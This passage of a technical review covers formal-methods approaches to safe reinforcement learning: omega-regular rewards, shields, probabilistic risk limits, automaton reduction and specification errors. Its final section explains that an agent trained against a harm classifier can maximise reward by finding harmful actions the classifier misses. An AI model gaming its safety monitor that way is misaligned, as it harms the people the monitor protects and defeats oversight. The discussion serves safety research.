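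Chang and Bansal's method is model-free and uses no numerical parameter of the environment. They run undiscounted Q-learning for reachability and prove that it converges in the limit, using the expected time to termination in place of the usual discount. The proof assumes that the agent cannot stay forever in any non-terminal region, which is false for a robot that is free to roam the corridors. Merging each such region into a single state restores the assumption, but someone first has to identify the regions. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives sample bounds that rely on a simulator that can start in any state, and leaves the omega-regular case to future research.

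### Where the method needs a model

An omega-regular learning agent does not need the environment's transition probabilities, or even a list of the possible transitions. The program tracks the automaton's state alongside the environment's as each observation comes in, so nobody has to build the product MDP beforehand. The common objection that formal methods need a model of the environment, which a learning agent does not have, is therefore only partly right here.

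The theorems assume that the product is finite, that the agent fully observes its state, and that the labels are correct. The labelling function requires a little modelling, since someone has to decide which sensor readings count as "trap".

Model checking computes a learned policy's exact probability of satisfying the specification from the transition probabilities of the product, so it requires a model of the environment, which the learner did not need. Researchers can use it on benchmarks because they wrote the environments themselves. An engineer working with a real pump can only test. A run of 100,000 steps without a failure supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the chance of failure is below about 3 in 100,000 per step, but no run, however long, can show that it is 0.

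In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call for a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof applies to the real environment only as far as the world model is accurate. Omega-regular learning offers a language for the specification and a way to train a policy towards it, but does not supply the world model.

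### Shields

Shielding is the main formal method for safety during learning. A shield is a component that stands between the agent and the environment and blocks or replaces actions that would break a safety specification. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, introduced it to reinforcement learning. The construction has five steps:

1. Write the safety requirement in temporal logic and translate it into an automaton that detects violations.
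2. Describe which outcomes can follow each action. This description, called an abstraction, needs no probabilities and can leave out everything that has no bearing on safety.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the agent picks an action and the environment replies with any outcome that the abstraction allows.
4. Compute the winning states, from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does.
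5. While the agent runs, allow an action only if all its possible outcomes are winning states.

If the floor beside the stairwell is so slippery that a robot standing there may slide in whatever it does, that spot is a losing state even before the robot falls, and the shield stops the robot from stepping onto it. A shield can list the permitted actions before the agent chooses or replace a forbidden action afterwards. Either way, it works with any learning algorithm because it doesn't depend on how the agent chooses. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) defines the most permissive shield as the one that allows the largest set of actions in every state. In the experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster.

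The main drawback, as they acknowledge, is that the designer needs at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe. The pump example shows how demanding this requirement is. If the abstraction allows for failure at both settings, the agent has no winning state. If it allows for failure only at B, the shield blocks B from the first step, but the designer must already have known that only B can fail, which is what the agent was supposed to find out.

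A shield also does not ensure that the agent learns its task; it only prevents unsafe actions, as *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) notes. A shielded robot could stand in the corridor forever without violating G ¬trap. No single action violates F G goal, so the shield has nothing to block. Omega-regular rewards cover both halves of the formula and need no abstraction, but they leave the agent unprotected while it explores.

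Classical shields block any action that carries even a tiny risk of an unavoidable violation, which can rule out most actions in an uncertain environment. Probabilistic shields tolerate some risk but need transition probabilities. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that the usual probabilistic shield can fail to keep the total risk within its limit. It blocks only actions that raise the lowest achievable risk by more than a set factor, so an agent can take several permitted risks that together exceed the limit.

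Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on total risk and leave every safe policy unchanged. For example, suppose an agent is sent to one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on total risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the agent chooses the fatal action in the first room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second, so it must either block a policy that meets the limit or allow one that exceeds it. Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that always respect the limit and become more permissive as they process more recorded behaviour.

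When no model exists, the agent can try to learn one. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) builds a model from the agent's recorded runs, computes a shield from it and repeats both steps as more runs come in. The method is meant to reduce violations during exploration rather than prevent them all, since early shields are based on little data.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) sets out what a shield can guarantee at each level of knowledge about the environment. The system trains a task policy to maximise reward and a backup policy solely to stay safe. It allows an action proposed by the task policy if the risk of ever violating the requirement is small enough, assuming the backup policy takes over immediately afterwards. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. The risks permitted at each step add up to no more than a fixed total. If the total is 5%, for example, the schedule could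 allow about 3% at the first step, 0.8% at the second, 0.3% at the third, and so on.

If the transition probabilities are known, this limit holds from the first step of training. If the system estimates them, the limit holds with high probability, but only after the agent has tried every action in every state many times, including the dangerous ones. A model-free version is only guaranteed to approach the required safety as training continues indefinitely. The last two versions also assume a known horizon within which the danger of an action becomes apparent. For a risk threshold of 1%, the faulty pump would need a horizon of about 10,000 steps, which the designer would have to know.

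### Combining a shield with a learned goal

A shield can enforce the G ¬trap part of the running formula while the agent learns from a faithful reward for the whole formula. The designer first computes the shield, then removes the blocked actions from the product MDP and applies the reward translation to what remains. If the shield's decisions depend only on the current state of the product, the result is still a finite MDP, so the theorems of Hahn and colleagues apply to it. For a suitable ζ, the highest-scoring policy is then the one most likely to satisfy the formula among those the shield permits.

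Depending on the environment, a shield can lower the best achievable probability of satisfying the formula. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, that policy never risks the stairwell, and the most permissive shield still allows it as long as the abstraction contains exactly the possible transitions. But suppose the only route to the charging bay passes the stairwell, with a one in ten chance of a fall. The best satisfaction probability is then 0.9 without a shield and 0 with a classical shield, because the shield blocks the route.

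A probabilistic shield with a 10% risk limit could leave the route open. Goodall and Belardinelli's safety theorem holds for any task policy, including one trained on an omega-regular reward. But their convergence theorem covers ordinary discounted reward. The risk their shield permits also changes from step to step, so the shielded environment is no longer the fixed finite MDP that Hahn's theorems assume. The agent would stay within the risk limit, but neither set of theorems shows that it would learn the policy most likely to reach the bay and stay there.

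## What experiments show about scale and about writing specifications

### Tests on small models

Hahn and colleagues first tested the sink construction in 2018, on 21 environments small enough for a computer to check every answer exactly. The environments had 3 to 122 states, and the automata had 1 to 25. Several environments were grids, including one where the agent had to collect three types of coupon while incurring at most one of two types of penalty. A model checker with full access to each environment confirmed the satisfaction probabilities the learner computed.

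In 19 of the 21 environments, the best achievable satisfaction probability was 1, so in theory any value of ζ would work. In practice, the choice of ζ mattered on the 41-state model, which was built to compare a policy that always fails with one that always succeeds. The learner trained for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps. Its estimate for the failing policy reached the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999, although it began to choose correctly at a lower ζ.

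The group's 2020 comparison of reward schemes used far more computing time but not much larger problems. Across its 11 problems, the largest product MDP had 462 states. Hahn and colleagues did 207,900 training runs, three for each combination of settings, which took over 100 days of CPU time. They then selected settings by two criteria. The first used only what a learner in an unknown environment could observe, and kept settings whose estimated reward was within 5% of the highest. The second used the model checker to discard settings whose policies fell more than 1% short of the best satisfaction probability.

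The fastest setting that met the first criterion failed the second on 6 of the 11 problems with the reward for reaching the sink, and on 2 with the discounted reward. Training times were otherwise similar, and Hahn and colleagues attribute the difference to the discounted reward's lower variance. An engineer with a real pump can apply only the first criterion, and would have accepted those inferior policies.

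A good policy on a benchmark is also weak evidence that the reward used to train it is faithful. The comparison included an unfaithful scheme that gives one unit of reward per accepting transition. On one problem, this scheme favours frequent but uncertain success, yet the selected run still produced the policy that is certain to succeed, because Q-learning had not converged to the reward-maximising policy.

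The group had already tried a neural network in 2019, on the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Hahn and colleagues required the cart to stay safe and to satisfy (F G x) ∨ (G F y). On the left two thirds of the track, the label alternated between x and y at each step. The right third was always labelled y, but reaching it meant crossing a barrier with a one-in-three chance of failure. The crossing is a needless risk because y keeps recurring on the left, so staying there satisfies the formula.

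Hahn and colleagues compared three automata for this formula. The limit-deterministic one, with 4 states, makes the agent bet once on either x or y. The slim automaton has 8 states. The third, built by hand with 4 states, is "forgiving" because the agent can bet on x repeatedly, lose, and still succeed through y. They conclude from the learning curves, each averaged over three runs, that the choice of automaton matters, but they give no satisfaction probabilities for the trained networks. The theorems for finite MDPs do not cover this case, because the cart's position and the pole's angle vary continuously.

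### Automaton, environment and reward

A task can be hard to learn because its automaton is large, its environment is large, or its rewards are rare. Progress on one of these problems helps little with the others.

The most recent progress by Schewe's collaborators is on the automaton. Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025), in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*, a paper that Schewe co-authored, shrink a good-for-MDPs automaton in four steps:

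1. Treat the agent's choice of automaton move as part of the input, which makes the automaton deterministic.
2. Read its accepting transitions as rejecting ones. The result recognises exactly the sequences that the original rejected, and it belongs to a type that a known algorithm can minimise quickly.
3. Run that algorithm.
4. Read the rejecting transitions as accepting again, and settle any choice that the minimisation introduced at random.

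The final automaton accepts each sequence with probability 1 or 0, and an optimal policy for its product yields an optimal policy for the original task. For a requirement on message acknowledgements, the method cut an automaton from 261 states to 21 in 0.14 seconds. Other automata shrank less. One for a formula with nested "until" operators went from 433 states to 249, and those for a family of fairness formulas did not shrink at all when they were produced by Owl, a heavily optimised translation tool.

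For formulas of the form G F φ, where a finite history can establish φ, Weinhuber and colleagues build a small automaton directly. Suppose that, infinitely often, a must occur with b exactly ten steps later. A deterministic automaton needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states to record at which of the last ten steps a occurred. The direct construction needs only 11, because it lets the agent pick one occurrence of a, count ten steps and start again if b does not occur. Automata from two standard constructions still had 514 and 1,024 states after the four-step reduction.

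Weinhuber and colleagues measured automaton sizes and construction times, and expect reinforcement learning to benefit. That is plausible, but the number of choices the automaton offers also matters. If the agent must get five automaton moves right by chance, it succeeds one time in 32 with two options per move and one time in 32,768 with eight. In their 2019 paper, Hahn and colleagues also argue for "cautious" automata, which offer a choice only after some evidence that it could succeed. For F G p, such an automaton might wait to see p twice in a row before letting the agent commit.

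Shrinking the automaton does not shrink the environment. The ten benchmarks that Kazemi and colleagues published in March 2026 have 4 to 2,592 environment states, and the largest product has 15,426 states, about 33 times as many as the largest in the 2020 comparison. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge Trivedi's Royal Society Wolfson fellowship, but their benchmarks are grids and other abstract problems, not medical devices.

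In their main test, Kazemi and colleagues never let the learner return to a starting state. They drew 200 random combinations of settings for each method and benchmark and trained each combination for 10 million steps. On many benchmarks, the sink method of Hahn and the two-discount method of Bozkurt never produced a successful policy, while the average-reward method succeeded with at least some settings on every benchmark. When they let the older methods restart, all three learned optimal policies, usually within seconds. On the largest benchmark, the average-reward method took 6.1 seconds, Hahn's took 3.9 and Bozkurt's took 2.3.

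The number of states did not determine how much training a problem needed. The average-reward method used 1.5 million steps on the largest benchmark and 12 million on a grid with half as many states. But all these methods keep a table with an entry for every state and action, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. An environment described by 20 yes-or-no facts can have 1,048,576 states, about 68 times as many as the largest product here. Kazemi and colleagues leave function approximation, which would replace the table with a neural network, to future work.

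Robotics has already moved to neural networks. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025) observe in their survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, that the complexity that makes learned robot policies capable also makes them hard to analyse. Falsification, a weaker alternative to model checking, searches for an input that leads to a violation of the specification, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

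Rare rewards are a separate difficulty, because even the discounted scheme gives rewards only at accepting transitions, and an agent exploring at random may never take one. Some logics give more frequent feedback. As Manganaris and colleagues explain, signal temporal logic works with real-valued measurements and assigns each behaviour a number for how far it satisfies or violates the formula. A drone told to stay two metres from a wall could learn from the difference between missing by a centimetre and missing by a metre. The logic also attaches time intervals to its operators, so a designer can write "finish within 60 seconds".

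### Correct formulas that are too coarse

A formula can state the task correctly and still give a learner too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that refines such formulas automatically. AutoSpec uses a logic for finite behaviour, in which the designer combines tasks of the form "reach this region while staying in that one" with "then" and "or". It represents the specification as a graph with one such task per edge.

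If the policy for an edge succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec looks at sample runs and tries four repairs in turn. It can narrow the target region or widen the area to avoid; add a waypoint; drop starting points that tend to fail; or route the agent through another part of the graph. In a nine-room grid whose goal region included a blocked room, narrowing the target raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. In another, the shortest path ran through a dangerous passage, and widening the area to avoid raised the rate from 30% to 75%.

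On a grid of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised success from near 0% to about 60% with a learner that explores the graph systematically, edge by edge. It could not help a second learner, which spreads its effort over all edges at once, because several edges produced no successful run to learn from. On random layouts of 100 rooms, success rose from about 20% to 60%, and average training time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds. All these figures come from five repetitions.

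Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run satisfying the refined specification also satisfies the original, so AutoSpec never loosens a requirement. But it may not add one that the designer left out. If a designer forgets to forbid the stairwell, AutoSpec would forbid it only if falling also kept the robot from its goal. The method makes a specification easier to learn, but doesn't check whether it expresses what the designer wants.

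### Formulas that miss the intention

The acknowledgement benchmark shows how easily a formula and its description can come apart. Weinhuber and colleagues introduce it as the requirement that an acknowledgement follow every message within a bounded number of steps. The formula has the shape

G (message sent → F (acknowledgement sent ∧ received within n steps)).

The bound n starts when the acknowledgement is sent. Nothing limits the wait before that, so a system that answers each message a year late satisfies the formula. This doesn't affect a test of automaton size, but a designer who relied on the description would get a system with no deadline for replying.

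Misplaced brackets can do similar damage. The survey by Manganaris and colleagues includes the example of an office robot that must never visit the conference room while it is occupied. The formula G (busy → ¬conference) expresses this rule, but (G busy) → ¬conference requires only that the robot not be in the room at the first step if the room is busy forever.

A formula can also match its description and still rank policies in a way the designer would reject. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, where an agent must reach a target and never enter an unsafe state. Action a is always safe and reaches the target half the time. Action b leads to the unsafe state 40% of the time. If b reaches the target in all other cases, it satisfies the formula with probability 0.6, against 0.5 for a. The formula treats missing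 the target safely and entering the unsafe state as equally bad, so a faithful reward trains the agent to choose b despite the 40% risk.

One reply is to split the formula and rank its parts. In their 2023 paper on multiple objectives, Hahn and colleagues let the designer rank specifications by priority. The agent maximises the probability of satisfying the first, then uses the second to choose among the policies that achieve this maximum, and so on. If safety is ranked first, the agent in Wagner's example picks *a*.

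The order of the objectives can matter a great deal. In one of Hahn's grids, a robot has to keep visiting one of two pairs of fields while avoiding dangerous ones, and each move may carry it one step or two. If both are equally likely, putting safety first guarantees that the robot stays safe, but it completes its rounds with a probability of only 0.5. Putting the rounds first guarantees them but lowers the probability of staying safe to 0.75. A strict order also allows no compromise, so if every move carried a one-in-a-million risk, a robot that put safety first would never move. The group's omega-regular reward machines also rank the specification strictly above the rewards.

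Hahn and colleagues also let the designer weight the objectives. In Wagner's example, if safety has weight w and reaching the target has weight 1 − w, action a scores w + 0.5(1 − w) and b scores 0.6 for any w, so the agent chooses a only if w is above 0.2. That threshold depends on the success rates of the two actions, so the designer has to guess the weight, as with the damage penalty in the patrol example.

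Wagner and colleagues propose treating safety as a separate constraint, so that the agent maximises the probability of reaching the target while avoiding the unsafe state with probability at least 0.9. The best policy then chooses b a quarter of the time, which gives a risk of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 and raises the chance of reaching the target from 0.5 to 0.525. This seems the best of the three replies for a designer who can say how much risk is tolerable, because that limit does not depend on the environment.

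But the limit applies to the average over all runs. In a quarter of them the agent takes an action with a 40% risk, and a bystander in one of those runs gets no benefit from the safety of the other runs. Wagner and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy that chooses randomly between two policies at the start and then follows the chosen one forever. One of the two may be safer and the other more effective. The first version of their paper is theoretical. Its algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and solves a linear program, and its guarantee is only asymptotic.

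### What would count as a label for harm

All these methods assume that the labels are given. Ambadkar and colleagues name accurate labelling functions as one of the two main difficulties in learning from logical specifications. They work with rooms and robot arms, where a label is a region of space. For an agent that writes messages and uses software on someone's behalf, the obvious safety formula is G ¬harm ("harm never occurs"), and the difficulty is deciding what to label as harm.

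A correct label for harm would have to be true at exactly the steps where the agent does harm, and the training system would have to be able to compute it. Whether a piece of medical advice does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, which the agent may never observe. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

A designer can instead use narrower labels that a program can check, such as "deleted a file outside the project folder" or "made a payment without approval". Formulas over these labels are useful and precise, but they cover only the harms that somebody thought to list.

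The alternative is to let a trained classifier decide what counts as harm, but this reintroduces reward misspecification through the label. An agent trained with a faithful reward learns to maximise the probability that the classifier never raises an alarm, so it can score perfectly by finding harmful actions that the classifier misses.

False alarms cause a different problem. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, independently each time. As with the faulty pump, an alarm is certain eventually, so every policy that keeps acting, careful or reckless, has a satisfaction probability of 0. The only way to satisfy the formula is to stop acting at some point. Limiting the rate of alarms instead would avoid this, but someone would have to choose the limit.

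Making machine-checked proofs easier to produce would help with a different part of the task, showing that a program meets its specification. A failed proof can also expose a requirement that contradicts another or that no program could meet. But a proof about G ¬harm uses the designer's definition of harm, and it would still hold if that definition left out the harms that matter most.
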